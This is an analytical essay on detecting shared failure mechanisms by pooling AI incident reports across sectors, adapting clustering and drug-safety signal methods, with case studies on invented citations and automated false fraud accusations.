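An analyst who relied on the silhouette score would also choose the sector grouping over the mechanism grouping they wanted. If distance is 1 minus similarity, each report in the sector grouping is 0.2 from its partner and an average of 0.9 from the other group, which gives a score of 0.78. In the mechanism grouping, the corresponding distances are 0.8 and 0.6, so the score is −0.25.

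Real reports probably behave in a similar way, since they usually contain much more about the setting and the harm than about the cause.

Studies of other kinds of text show the same effect. Fan, Sachan and colleagues pooled summaries of congressional bills with senators' tweets in *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025). Some of the resulting clusters consisted mostly of bills and others mostly of tweets, even when both dealt with immigration. They suggest this is partly because developers often train embedding models on batches of text from a single source, which gives the models little training in matching texts from different sources.

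The toy example also roughly shows how strong a remedy must be. Halving the sector's part from 0.8 to 0.4 would still leave it twice as large as the mechanism's. An analyst would have to remove more than three-quarters of the original 0.8 before reports with the same mechanism became the closest pairs.

### Clustering a short causal summary

The most direct remedy is to summarise the cause of each incident in a sentence or two and cluster the summaries instead of the full reports. For the hospital algorithm, the summary might be "the system predicted a recorded quantity that differed from the organisation's real goal". The summary for COMPAS, the criminal risk score, could be almost identical, so the two would be placed close together.

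Several projects have used parts of this approach. *FAIL* (Anandayuvaraj, Tewari and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches the news for software failures. A language model summarises each article, the program compares embeddings of the summaries, and the language model checks the likely matches. The system found 2,457 failures in 4,184 articles. On 31 failures that the researchers had analysed by hand, its merging of articles scored 0.98 out of 1. But the summaries described whole failures, and the aim was again to match accounts of the same event.

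*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) comes closer to separating the failure from its setting. It simulated conversations between chatbots and people in crisis, then clustered the harmful responses separately from the scenarios to look for distinct types of failure. Some of the setting will still remain, since a response to someone with anorexia, for example, is likely to mention food. The study also covered only one kind of system.

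No published study seems to have tested whether causal summaries bring together AI incidents from different sectors that are known to share a cause. Such grouping is likely to be difficult because a summary can contain a cause only if the report does, and language models often restate the harm when they cannot find one. Even cloud companies, which explain their outages in more detail than most organisations, do not always supply causes in a usable form. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026) collected 3,087 reports from three providers but extracted root causes only from the 127 published by Microsoft Azure.

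Whoever writes the summaries also does much of the grouping, by deciding how broadly to define a mechanism. A summary that mentions "a misleading proxy" will match the hospital case with Earnest's scorecard, while one that mentions "the wrong target" may not. The clustering program mostly reproduces that decision. Analysts should therefore fix the level of detail in advance and have each summary written without reference to the others. They could then repeat the process with a different writer or model to see which groups reappear.

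Grouping failures is easier when engineers can use system logs. *LogPilot*, a 2025 system for diagnosing faults in online services, converts the log of each request into an embedding. It starts with each request in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups until their similarity falls below a threshold. A language model then analyzes one typical request from each group. A log records what the software did, so similar logs are a better clue to a shared cause than similar news stories. But public incident databases rarely contain logs, and a hospital's logs would probably look quite different from a bank's.

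### Masking sector words

Another option is to replace words that reveal the sector. "The hospital denied the patient care" and "the bank denied the customer a loan" could both become "the organisation denied the person a service". This takes little effort, and an analyst can see exactly what has changed.

Apparently no one has properly tested it on AI incidents. Fan and colleagues note that Thompson and Mimno had earlier dealt with a similar problem in topic models by adjusting the vocabulary, but that this approach does not carry over to embeddings, which draw on more than individual words. Raghupathi and colleagues removed platform names from one of their word clouds, but names such as Google and Facebook remained among the characteristic words of their clusters.

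Masking can fail by removing too little. A report that no longer mentions hospitals may still refer to chronic conditions, readmission and sepsis, and an embedding will place these terms close together. A longer list of masked words would catch more such terms, but it might also remove the cause of the failure. In the hospital case, "healthcare costs" is both a sector phrase and the faulty prediction target. In the Earnest case, "default rate" is both a lending term and the disputed input.

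A possible compromise is to mask people, places and organisations but replace technical quantities with their roles. "Healthcare costs" could become "the predicted quantity" and "default rate" could become "an input". But assigning these roles requires understanding each incident, and someone who understands it that well could write a causal summary instead.

### Removing the sector component

It is also possible to leave the text alone and edit the embeddings. Fan and colleagues treat an embedding as a sum:

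embedding = content + source + other influences + noise

They then remove information about the source from the embeddings using LEACE, a method developed by another team. LEACE makes the smallest change to the embeddings that leaves no linear relationship between them and the source labels. It does this by finding the matrix P that minimises the average of ‖Px − x‖² while making the covariance of Px and the source labels zero, where x is an embedding.

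Fan and colleagues clustered about 3,200 newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders that people had already sorted into 21 policy topics. They measured purity, the share of documents that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. The change raised purity for all ten embedding models, from 0.21–0.33 to 0.30–0.48. For German and Italian summaries of the same Swiss court cases, removing the language component raised the rate at which one model ranked the correct counterpart first from 18% to 83%.

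An analyst could do the same with sector labels instead of source labels, but nobody seems to have tried it on AI incidents. The method needs a reliable label for every record, and it can fail when there are too many small categories. When Fan and colleagues tried to remove the influence of dozens of news outlets, many with only a few articles each, matching did not improve.

The bigger problem is that sectors and mechanisms are not independent. Fan and colleagues assume in their basic model that content and source are uncorrelated, and warn that the method may distort the content when they are correlated. Suppose nine in ten hospital failures involve a wrong prediction target, but only one in ten lending failures does. If a report scores +1 when it involves a wrong target and −1 when it does not, the hospitals' average is 0.8 and the lenders' is −0.8. In this simple case, removing the sector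 component means subtracting those averages.

| Report | Original score | Sector average | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, wrong target | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Hospital, other cause | −1 | 0.8 | −1.8 |
| Lender, wrong target | 1 | −0.8 | 1.8 |
| Lender, other cause | −1 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

The two wrong-target reports started with the same score but are now 1.6 apart. The hospital's wrong-target report is only 0.4 from a typical lending failure with a different cause, so a clustering program would group it with that failure instead of with the other wrong-target report. Pooling ought to help most in this situation, when a mechanism is familiar in one sector and just beginning to appear in another.

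Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) tested whether an unwanted influence can be removed from document embeddings without labels in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* They grouped the embeddings with k-means, assumed the groups reflected the unwanted influence, and removed it. On 8,352 Swiss court summaries in three languages, the groups matched the languages so closely that this worked as well as using the true language labels. The share of searches that found a matching summary in the top ten rose from 49% to 97%.

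That success is also a warning about clustering, because k-means and the silhouette score picked out the languages even though nobody had specified language as a criterion. Running the same program on AI incidents could produce well-separated groups that reflect only how people assembled the collection. The method also doesn't reliably detect differences between sources. On summaries of US Supreme Court cases from two sources, one embedding model produced two groups that were almost unrelated to the source.

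Removing more of the embedding does not always improve the grouping. On the policy documents, Kiepura and colleagues tried a broader method that hid the source more thoroughly than the k-means version, but topic purity was 0.26, compared with 0.32 for k-means and 0.24 with no removal. Some information about the source can also survive in a form that a linear test mostly misses. After the researchers used the true labels to remove the language component from the Swiss summaries, a linear test could barely detect the language (0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but a neural network still scored 0.92.

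Kiepura and colleagues did not study what happens when the unwanted influence is correlated with the content, so the sector problem remains untested. Before removing anything, an analyst could at least look for this problem by checking whether the known causes are spread unevenly across the sectors.

### Counting cause labels by sector

If each incident has a cause label, analysts can also compare labels instead of measuring similarity between texts. They can tabulate causes by sector and look for causes that appear in several sectors. Sector vocabulary then affects the results only by influencing the person or model assigning the labels.

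Detloff (2024), in *Exploring the extent of similarities in software failures across industries using LLMs*, grouped reports of general software failures. He took the stated causes from Anandayuvaraj and colleagues' database and had GPT-3.5 choose one of ten labels for each. "Security vulnerability" was the most common label in six of the seven industries, including finance, healthcare and government. In the seventh, transportation, the most common label was "functionality bug".

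The label is so broad that it could cover a weak password in one industry and a coding error in another, so its spread across most of the economy may not reflect a shared mechanism. Some of the other labels, such as "outage" and "data breach", describe what happened instead of why. The model was also right only 76% of the time on a test of 90 articles. The database comes from news stories, so security flaws may lead the table partly because journalists like to write about them.

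Labeling incidents more precisely requires better evidence about what caused them. *Compound AI System Reliability*, a 2026 study of products that combine several AI components, used 150 incidents and excluded any without a documented root cause analysis. Two researchers coded each incident independently, then merged their codes into 23 failure modes according to where in the system the failure began. These categories are specific enough to suggest repairs. One of them, out-of-date search indexes, accounted for about 11% of the incidents. But 53 of the reports came privately from companies, and the other 97 came from the public records of open-source projects, where engineers discuss faults in detail. Hospitals, lenders and employers seldom publish comparable records.

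Counting labels also cannot reveal a mechanism that nobody has named, and finding such mechanisms is the main attraction of clustering. An analyst can reduce this problem by reading the incidents labelled "other" or "unknown" and adding new labels when several seem alike, but must then relabel the older incidents too.

### Grouping by a common fix

A language model can also compare incidents directly, without calculating distances between them. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, a 2026 paper, includes instructions for doing this with records of AI failures. The model puts two incidents in the same group if the same concrete measure could have detected or prevented both. The groups should be broad enough to recur across different tasks, technologies and users, but narrow enough to have a specific remedy. The instructions also rule out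 vague labels such as "poor performance".

This is close to the same-fix test for a shared mechanism, and it depends less on sector vocabulary than comparing wording does. But if a report never explains the cause, the model has little basis for choosing a remedy. The paper's rule against reporting a failure to detect a defect instead of the defect itself should at least help exclude answers such as "test the system more carefully".

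Checking every pair of incidents with a language model would also be expensive, because the AIID's roughly 1,800 incidents make about 1.6 million pairs. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues reduced the cost by using embeddings to choose which pairs the model would check, but a shortlist based on raw text would bring back the original problem. In the toy example, a cut-off of 0.3 would discard both pairs with a shared mechanism before they reached the model. A shortlist based on causal summaries or broad cause labels would be safer. The analyst could also include some random pairs from different sectors to estimate how many good matches the shortlist was missing.

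## Testing whether a group is a real signal

Before paying to investigate a candidate group, an analyst needs some idea of whether it contains more incidents than chance and ordinary reporting habits would produce. Drug regulators have a similar problem. They receive millions of voluntary reports of suspected side effects and have to pick out the few combinations of drug and side effect that deserve a closer look, usually without knowing how many people took each drug.

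### How drug regulators screen voluntary reports

The standard method is disproportionality analysis. Analysts compare how often a side effect appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all the others. They start with a 2×2 table, such as this one with invented numbers:

| | Liver failure | Other side effects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 10 | b = 190 | 200 |
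| All other drugs | c = 290 | d = 19,510 | 19,800 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the two rows:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

Liver failure makes up 5% of the reports about drug X and about 1.5% of the reports about other drugs, so the PRR is about 3.4. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes a common rule for flagging a combination of a drug and a reaction. The combination needs a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a score of at least 4 on a chi-square test, which measures how far the counts depart from chance. Drug X and liver failure meet the rule, with a chi-square score of about 14.

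The table omits people who took drug X without trouble, so the ratio describes reporting and does not show that the drug makes liver failure 3.4 times as likely.

Ratios also become unstable when counts are small. The expected number of reports, if the drug and the side effect were unrelated, is:

E = (a + b) × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + c + d)

For drug X that is 3, so the 10 observed reports are 3.3 times the expected number. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, give the example of a combination with one report against 0.01 expected. The ratio is 100, but it rests on a single report. Shrinkage methods pull such ratios towards 1. The simplest version adds half a report to both numbers:

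shrunken ratio = (observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)

The ratio of 100 falls to 2.94, while drug X's ratio falls only from 3.3 to 3.0 because it is based on more reports. Some studies, such as *Cardiovascular Toxicities of Ibrutinib*, take the base-2 logarithm of the adjusted ratio and call it the information component. A value of 0 means as many reports as expected, and 1 means roughly twice as many.

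The gamma-Poisson shrinker uses the whole database to set how much it shrinks each ratio. It models the ratios as a mixture of two groups, a large one of unremarkable combinations with ratios near 1 and a small one of real associations, and estimates the distribution of ratios in each. Analysts often flag a combination only if there is at least a 95% probability that its true ratio is above 2.

The threshold can matter as much as the method. When Tan and colleagues screened five opioids for ten mental health side effects in the World Health Organization's database, the gamma-Poisson shrinker flagged six of the ten for codeine. A newer method flagged all ten, but its threshold for the ratio was just above 1.

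### Known failures of the method

News coverage can create an apparent signal. After the cholesterol drug cerivastatin was withdrawn, for example, reports of severe muscle damage increased for related drugs too, which Cutroneo and colleagues call a "ripple effect". The illness a drug treats can also create an apparent signal. Diabetes itself raises the risk of pancreatitis, so reports may link pancreatitis to diabetes drugs that did not cause it. The opposite error, masking, occurs when many reports about one well-known side effect make a rarer one harder to detect.

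Shrinkage does not fix these problems. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* cites work by Ghosh and Dewanji showing that reporting bias affects two of the main shrinkage methods. If publicity triples the number of reports, the count may be large enough that shrinkage barely changes it.

For these reasons, Cutroneo and colleagues treat a statistical flag as a first pass. Someone then has to check whether the association is new and read the reports behind it.

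### What carries over to AI incidents

Disproportionality analysis does not need exposure data, because it uses the other reports in the database as the comparison. That makes it attractive for AI incidents, but its results depend heavily on which other reports the analyst includes. Suppose a mechanism accounts for 10 of 200 hospital incidents and 40 of 800 incidents elsewhere. Both shares are 5%, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 1. If the database's editors then add 1,000 deepfake scams that don't involve the mechanism, the share elsewhere falls to 2.2% and the hospital PRR rises to 2.25, even though the hospital reports are unchanged.

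Drug databases also have a list of products and a standard vocabulary for side effects, which AI databases lack. If analysts substituted sectors for drugs and mechanisms for side effects, the method would find mechanisms peculiar to one sector, when they want mechanisms shared across sectors. A mechanism that was equally common in every sector would have a PRR of 1 everywhere, so analysts would never flag it.

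Comparing each sector with its own past avoids this. If a mechanism accounted for 2% of past hospital reports, and 50 hospital reports arrive this month, the expected number involving that mechanism is one. This comparison adjusts for changes in the total number of reports but not for changes in how much hospitals use AI, which require a separate correction for exposure. Where reports name a product, the analyst can also put products in the rows, as drug regulators do, and check whether the association holds within each sector.

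### The statistical case for pooling

Suppose we expect one report of a mechanism this month in each of four sectors (healthcare, finance, hiring and government), but each sector receives three. All twelve reports concern separate incidents. These numbers are invented, but counts this small are realistic for many mechanisms.

If reports arrive independently at a steady rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing k or more when E are expected:

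P(k or more) = 1 − Σ e^(−E) × E^i ÷ i!, summed from i = 0 to k − 1

When a sector has three reports in a month against one expected, the probability of a count at least that high by chance is about 0.08, or about one month in 12. Four such sectors together have 12 reports against four expected, and the probability falls to about 0.0009. Pooling adds no new reports, but chance is much less likely to produce a modest excess in four sectors at once than in one.

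The 0.0009 is the probability of getting a count this high if nothing unusual is happening. The probability that the group is a fluke is different, because it also depends on how common real shared mechanisms are.

The test also depends on the expected number of reports, which an analyst may have estimated from a few old reports. If the expected number is really two per sector rather than one, the pool has 12 reports against an expected eight, and the probability of seeing at least that many by chance rises to 0.11.

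### How the pooled result can mislead

The calculation assumes that reports in different sectors arrive independently, but one wave of news can raise all four counts. Suppose news coverage triples reports of the mechanism in every sector in one month out of ten. In those months the expected pooled count is 12, and the probability of at least 12 reports is more than half. Across all months, the probability of 12 or more is about 0.055, or 60 times the original figure.

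It can be hard to tell whether a rise in reports reflects an event or the news coverage of it. A new formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox went on sale in France in March 2017, and the media began reporting side effects in July. *AI-based Approach for Safety Signals Detection from Social Networks* (2022) describes a French health forum where the phrase "side effects" appeared 8 times in 2016, 183 times in 2017 and 14 times in 2019. The researchers concluded that an early signal was detectable from May 2017. But the peak ran from August 2017 to January 2018, after the coverage began, so many of the later posts may have been responses to it.

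The total cannot distinguish publicity from a faulty component that all four sectors share. Nor does it show where the reports came from. Twelve reports from a single sector produce the same pooled probability as three from each. Removing the largest sector exposes the difference:

| Reports in the four sectors | Pooled probability | Left after removing the largest sector | Probability of what is left |
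|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.0009 | 9 reports, 3 expected | 0.004 |
| 6, 2, 2, 2 | 0.0009 | 6 reports, 3 expected | 0.08 |
| 12, 0, 0, 0 | 0.0009 | 0 reports, 3 expected | 1 |

The last row is overwhelming evidence of a problem in one sector and no evidence of a shared one.

### Checks on a candidate group

Drug safety offers a precedent for requiring a signal to appear in several places. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre screens the World Health Organization's database for pairs of a drug and a suspected side effect, and ranks them with a score called vigiRank. The score rises with the number of countries where a pair is reported disproportionately often, and with the number of recent and well-documented reports. A pair with only disproportionate reporting scores 0.023 out of a possible 0.34.

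*vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) compares this ranking method with the centre's earlier use of disproportionality alone. Staff working down the vigiRank list confirmed 6 signals from 194 initial assessments (3.1%), compared with 19 from 1,592 (1.2%) under the old method. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two methods were used in different years by partly different staff, and six signals is a small number.

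For AI incidents, analysts should count suppliers as well as sectors. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether the same model's failures in many deployments are one incident or many. Analysts can run the test with each way of counting. Twelve failures of one supplier's product in four sectors could be good evidence of a faulty shared component but would be poor evidence that developers keep making the same design choice, because only one developer made it.

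Duplicates are the easiest problem to fix. If three of the 12 reports describe incidents already counted, the pool has nine incidents against an expected four, and the probability rises from 0.0009 to 0.02. The analyst must also remove duplicates from the older reports, or the expected number will be too high.

Next, the analyst can drop each source in turn to see whether the result depends on one newspaper, campaign group or research team. Kumar and colleagues did this with the Agent Incident Registry, where 24% of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action involved actual harm. When they removed each of the ten largest sources in turn, the share ranged from 23% to 31%. Removing all ten together raised it to 40%. Treating records from the same source as a block widened the uncertainty interval around the original 24% from 20–29% to 15–38%. Because the records are related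 in ways such as sharing a source, Kumar and colleagues do not report any significance test that assumes independence.

Shuffling labels can test whether incidents grouped by mechanism have anything else in common. Suppose eight of the 12 incidents in a group involved the same supplier's model. The analyst randomly reassigns the mechanism label among incidents from the same sector and month, repeats this 10,000 times, and counts how often eight or more of the labelled incidents involve that model. If this happens only 30 times, chance alone would rarely produce such a strong link between mechanism and model (p ≈ 0.003).

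Shuffling only within each sector and month preserves each sector's monthly count of labelled incidents, so a news wave about the mechanism, or one sector's preference for that supplier, cannot create the link by itself. But the shuffle cannot test whether 12 is a surprising number, because the total never changes. The result would also be misleading if the news had been about that supplier, because reporters would then be more likely to name it.

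Finally, the analyst should write down the group's definition and test it on later incidents. A clustering program groups incidents that look alike, so finding that they look alike in the same data is weak evidence that the group is real. Later incidents provide a fair test if the people coding them do not know which group is being tested. Waiting for these incidents is a serious disadvantage, though, because the method is meant to give early warning.

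### The cost of searching widely

An analyst who tests 50 mechanisms every month runs 600 tests a year. With a threshold of 0.05, chance would produce about 30 false alarms a year. With a threshold of 0.001, the average falls to 0.6, but there is still a 45% chance of at least one if the tests are independent. The pooled result of 0.0009 is just below the 0.001 threshold.

To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% a year, the analyst could divide 0.05 by 600, for a threshold of about 0.00008. The pool would then need 14 reports instead of 12. When only four reports are expected a month, waiting for the two extra reports could mean that more people are harmed in the meantime.

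Accepting some false alarms and estimating their share may be more practical. If the 0.001 threshold produces six flags in a year and chance alone would produce 0.6 on average, about one in ten is probably false. Investigating the flags would then be a good use of time, unless many of the remaining ones come from reporting bias.

The true number of tests is usually larger than it looks. An analyst who tries three definitions of each mechanism and four time periods runs 7,200 tests a year, many of them overlapping. Clustering makes the number harder to establish because the program compares a huge number of possible groupings before the analyst sees any. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug-safety studies, most of which did not deal with this problem adequately. Testing on later data also helps, because the analyst then tests only a few groups chosen in advance.

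### Confirming a common cause

A group that passes these checks has more incidents than chance or publicity can easily explain. The incidents could still have different causes, so someone has to re-examine each one.

Ezell and colleagues describe the records that investigators need for AI agents, which act through tools such as browsers and payment accounts. The table matches some of those records to possible common causes, and its last column lists results that would suggest the incidents do not belong together.

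| Suspected common cause | Records needed | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a shared model | Exact model version, settings, access to rerun the model | The failure continues when investigators swap the model |
| The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) | System prompts, change logs | The organisations' instructions differ in the relevant part |
| Faulty software around the model | Logs from each component, change logs | The component worked normally in some of the incidents |
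| False, missing or malicious information | User requests, and the web pages, emails or files that the agent read | Only some of the agents received such information |
| A faulty tool | Tool version, error messages, the tool's state at the time | The tool returned correct results |

The AI system's exact version is probably the most useful item to record. Ezell and colleagues recommend including it in every incident report, partly because investigators need it to recreate a failure. Change logs help date when a fault could have begun. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed a change to the system prompt. Users' complaints would have covered many topics, but investigators could use a change log to trace them to one edit.

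Many agents also write out their reasoning as they work. These traces can show whether an agent overlooked information, misunderstood it, made a poor decision or carried out a good one badly. Ezell and colleagues caution that the written reasoning does not always match how the model reached its answer, so investigators should test any explanation a trace suggests.

The best test is to recreate the failure with the same version and settings, then change only the suspected cause. If the same change stops the failure in both a hospital's system and a bank's, that is strong evidence of a common mechanism. Scoring systems fall outside a framework designed for agents, but the equivalent test is to change the prediction target or an input, as researchers did for both the hospital algorithm and the tax audits. Those two cases support a shared mechanism without any unusual rise in reports, so such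 a rise can help investigators choose what to examine but isn't required.

Evidence can disappear before an investigation starts. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if they violated its policies. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies kept nothing. If a group takes three months to become noticeable, the logs from its first incidents may already be gone. Analysts should therefore ask organisations to preserve records as soon as a group looks worth investigating.

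Analysts should also decide in advance what would lead them to dissolve the group. The clearest reason is that its incidents need different fixes. Suppose replacing a model stops the failure at a bank, but a hospital's failure came from staff who ignored correct warnings. Analysts should then remove the hospital incident from the group, and the remaining incidents must pass the breadth check again. If nobody can obtain the logs, the common cause is unconfirmed. Analysts should not dissolve the group for that reason, but they should not describe it as established either.

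### Dismiss, watch, investigate or warn

The Uppsala centre's process is a reasonable model for deciding what to do with a group. Its staff sent 18 of the 194 combinations on the vigiRank list for in-depth assessment, and experts confirmed six. Staff could also keep a combination under review until more reports arrived. A similar procedure for AI incidents could have four outcomes:

| Decision | When to choose it | What to do next |
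|---|---|---|
| Dismiss | The excess disappears after removing duplicates, or the incidents need different fixes | Record the reason, so that nobody later mistakes the same group for a new one |
| Watch | There is an excess, but it depends on one source, follows a burst of publicity or has not appeared in later data | Fix the definition, ask organisations to keep their logs, and count new incidents |
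| Investigate | The excess is broad and survives the checks, or a few well-documented cases point to the same cause | Obtain versions, logs and change records from at least two sectors, and try to recreate the failure |
| Warn | Investigators confirm the cause in at least two sectors, or the possible harm is too serious to wait for confirmation | Tell organisations that use similar systems what to check, and how certain the finding is |

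An early warning that only asks organisations to run a test can rest on weaker evidence than one that advises them to switch off a system, because patients or applicants may depend on that system.

In the invented example, three reports from each of four sectors would justify an investigation if they came from different sources and did not follow a wave of news coverage. Twelve reports from one sector would not count as a cross-sector signal, but the analyst should still send them to that sector's regulator.

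## Whether pooling gives earlier warning than sector review

Sector bodies often uncover serious failures eventually, so the case for pooling depends heavily on speed. Lead time measures how much faster pooling would have been:

lead time = date sector review acted − date a pooled review could have warned

If a regulator acted in June and a pooled review could have warned in January, the lead time is five months. A negative lead time means the regulator was faster. The date of the pooled warning can depend only on reports that were public at the time, because later investigations make the cause look obvious.

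Choosing the sector's date is harder. For example, newspapers were reporting the false debts from Robodebt, Australia's income-averaging scheme, by January 2017. The table shows the lead time a pooled review would have given if it had issued a warning that month.

| Date chosen for sector review | Lead time |
|---|---|
| December 2014: government lawyers advise internally that the averaging does not fit the law | −25 months |
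| April 2017: the Commonwealth Ombudsman describes the averaging | 3 months |
| November 2019: the government concedes in court | 34 months |
| July 2023: a royal commission reports | 78 months |

Pooling has a lead of three months over the ombudsman's report, which is the fairest comparison because both are public warnings. Measuring against the royal commission instead would make pooling look better, with a lead of six and a half years.

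Different sectors also discover a shared mechanism at different times. Suppose a health regulator explains a mechanism in March 2022, a pooled review flags it in January 2023, and a financial regulator discovers it in June 2024. The pooled review is 10 months later than the health regulator but 17 months earlier than the financial regulator. However, the financial regulator could have learned of the mechanism 27 months earlier by reading the health regulator's report. A fair test therefore has to compare clustering with sectors simply sharing their reports, as well as with sectors working alone.

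### What a fair test would require

No published study seems to have measured whether clustering AI incidents from several sectors gives earlier warning than sector review. Abraham and colleagues came closest when they compared news-based records of self-driving car incidents with mandatory collision reports. But both sources covered only that sector, and the study compared trends in risk rather than the discovery of a failure mechanism.

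Researchers could run such a test on old reports. They would need to choose the mechanisms before running the clustering program, since hindsight makes it easy to pick out the groups that later turned out to matter. They would also need the date on which a responsible body first recognised each mechanism. Even in drug safety, existing lists of side effects did not record when regulators had recognised each one, so Kefala, Painter and colleagues (2026) compiled a dated list in *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset*.

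The researchers would then rebuild the pool as it stood each month, including publication delays. Allmendinger and colleagues found that databases dated incidents a median of 117 days after the harm began, among incidents with both dates. For a quarter of them, the gap was at least 485 days. The true delay can be even longer when editors add old events, so the test should use the day each entry became public.

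Language models can also bring hindsight into the test. A model trained in 2026 was probably trained on text about Robodebt, so its summary of a January 2017 article may include a cause that the journalist did not know. To avoid this, researchers could use an older model, or choose mechanisms that officials confirmed only after the model's training ended.

Finally, the test has to count false alarms and misses. A program that flags hundreds of groups a month will probably catch most real mechanisms early, but nobody could investigate every group. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, which covers drug monitoring in Europe, describes the alert threshold as a balance between early detection, the number of signals and the staff available. One solution is to fix the number of alerts, at perhaps ten a month, and measure lead time. The results should include mechanisms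 the program never flagged, because otherwise the average lead time will reflect only the mechanisms it caught.

### Fabricated references

Without such a test, dated records of past failures give some idea of what pooling might have achieved. One of the best-documented failures is language models inventing references to papers or court cases.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, lawyers filed a brief in March 2023 citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers told the court they could not find the decisions. The New York Times reported the story in May, and in June the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The lawyer who had used ChatGPT said he had not realised it could invent cases.

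Medicine had a published warning ten days before the lawyers filed their brief. Alkaissi and McFarlane reported in the journal *Cureus* that they had asked ChatGPT for references on a medical question. None of the five papers it cited existed.

| Date | Field | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Medicine | *Cureus* publishes the test of ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | Courts | Lawyers file the brief in *Mata* |
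| May 2023 | Courts | The press reports the case, and a federal judge in Texas requires lawyers to certify that they have checked any AI-generated text |
| May 2023 | Medical publishing | The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells authors to check AI output because it can sound authoritative and be wrong |
| July 2023 | Government | Australia's Digital Transformation Agency gives officials similar advice |
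| May 2025 | Government and health | A US government report on children's health cites studies that do not exist |
| July 2025 | Consultancy | The Australian government publishes a Deloitte report with invented references |
| January 2026 | Academic publishing | The company GPTZero reports more than 100 invented citations in about 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference |

A pooled review could have matched the medical test with the court case by the end of May 2023, two years before the American health report. But it would have given warning hardly any earlier than the bodies responsible for each field, which were issuing their own warnings at about the same time. A pool limited to incidents might have missed the match, since the *Cureus* test harmed nobody and the AIID would probably classify it as an issue rather than an incident.

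Deloitte had particularly good reason to know about the problem. In November 2023, a group of Australian academics apologised for a Senate inquiry submission that accused Deloitte and other firms of involvement in scandals that never happened. One of them had used Google's chatbot Bard, and Deloitte had complained to the Senate. Less than two years later, Deloitte gave the government a report that included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. It repaid part of its roughly A$440,000 fee and disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model.

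People therefore knew of the warning but failed to act on it. They also knew the remedy, which was simply to check that each reference existed. A pooled record might still have helped persuade managers who thought of invented references as a lawyers' problem. That would have been useful, but it would not have required a program that can discover unknown mechanisms.

### False accusations of fraud and overpayment

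The history of false accusations is longer and more serious. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that could accuse people of fraud without human review. According to court records, it sometimes spread a claimant's earnings for a quarter evenly across the weeks. Someone who had worked for only part of the quarter then appeared to have hidden income in the rest. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 automated fraud findings and concluded that 93% were wrong.

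Robodebt made almost the same mistake, spreading a year's income evenly over fortnights rather than a quarter's income over weeks. In both cases, the agency could have prevented the false debts by using people's actual earnings for each period. The two cases therefore pass the test for a shared failure, although both occurred in the same sector, public benefits.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had a different technical cause. The tax office's risk model selected parents for checks, and officials could then demand repayment of a whole year's benefit over a small error such as a missing signature. As in the other two cases, officials treated a suspicion as a finding and left people to prove their innocence, often without telling them what they had supposedly done wrong.

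Some companies have behaved similarly. In December 2022, the car rental company Hertz agreed to pay about $168 million to settle 364 claims over its reports of stolen cars, including claims from customers who said police had wrongly arrested them. Little public evidence shows how far software was to blame. The case of the UK Post Office, a state-owned commercial business, is much better documented. Its accounting system, Horizon, showed money missing from branches when none was, and the Post Office prosecuted the people who ran them. Horizon was not AI, so an AI incident database might exclude it.

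| System | Early public account | Evidence that the organisation already knew | Official turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, UK | May 2009: the magazine *Computer Weekly* | July 2013: a lawyer advises the Post Office that its expert witness had failed to disclose known bugs | December 2019: the High Court finds that bugs could create false shortfalls |
| MiDAS, Michigan | April 2015: a federal lawsuit | Little public evidence from before the launch | 2015: the agency stops fully automated fraud findings |
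| Robodebt, Australia | January 2017: newspaper reports | December 2014: internal legal advice | November 2019: the government concedes in court |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | August 2017: the National Ombudsman's report | 2017: a tax office lawyer writes that the office acted wrongly and should compensate parents | January 2021: the government resigns |

Michigan is the most plausible case where pooling could have supplied a missing warning, but a pooling program would have had no well-known earlier case of the same averaging to match it with. The Horizon case was already public and involved the same broader practice of trusting the computer over the person. No one knows whether a warning based on Horizon would have persuaded Michigan to change the design of MiDAS.

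Australia could have learned from Michigan, where claimants sued more than a year before Robodebt's automated letters began in 2016. But the Australian government's own lawyers had already advised against income averaging. Officials who set that advice aside would probably not have acted on a warning from an incident database.

The 2014 advice was internal, however, so Australians who received false debts in January 2017 did not know about it and could not use it. If a public database had linked their letters to Michigan's, they and their lawyers would have had a clearer argument and an example of a government backing down. Sharing a single well-described case from Michigan would have done the same without clustering.

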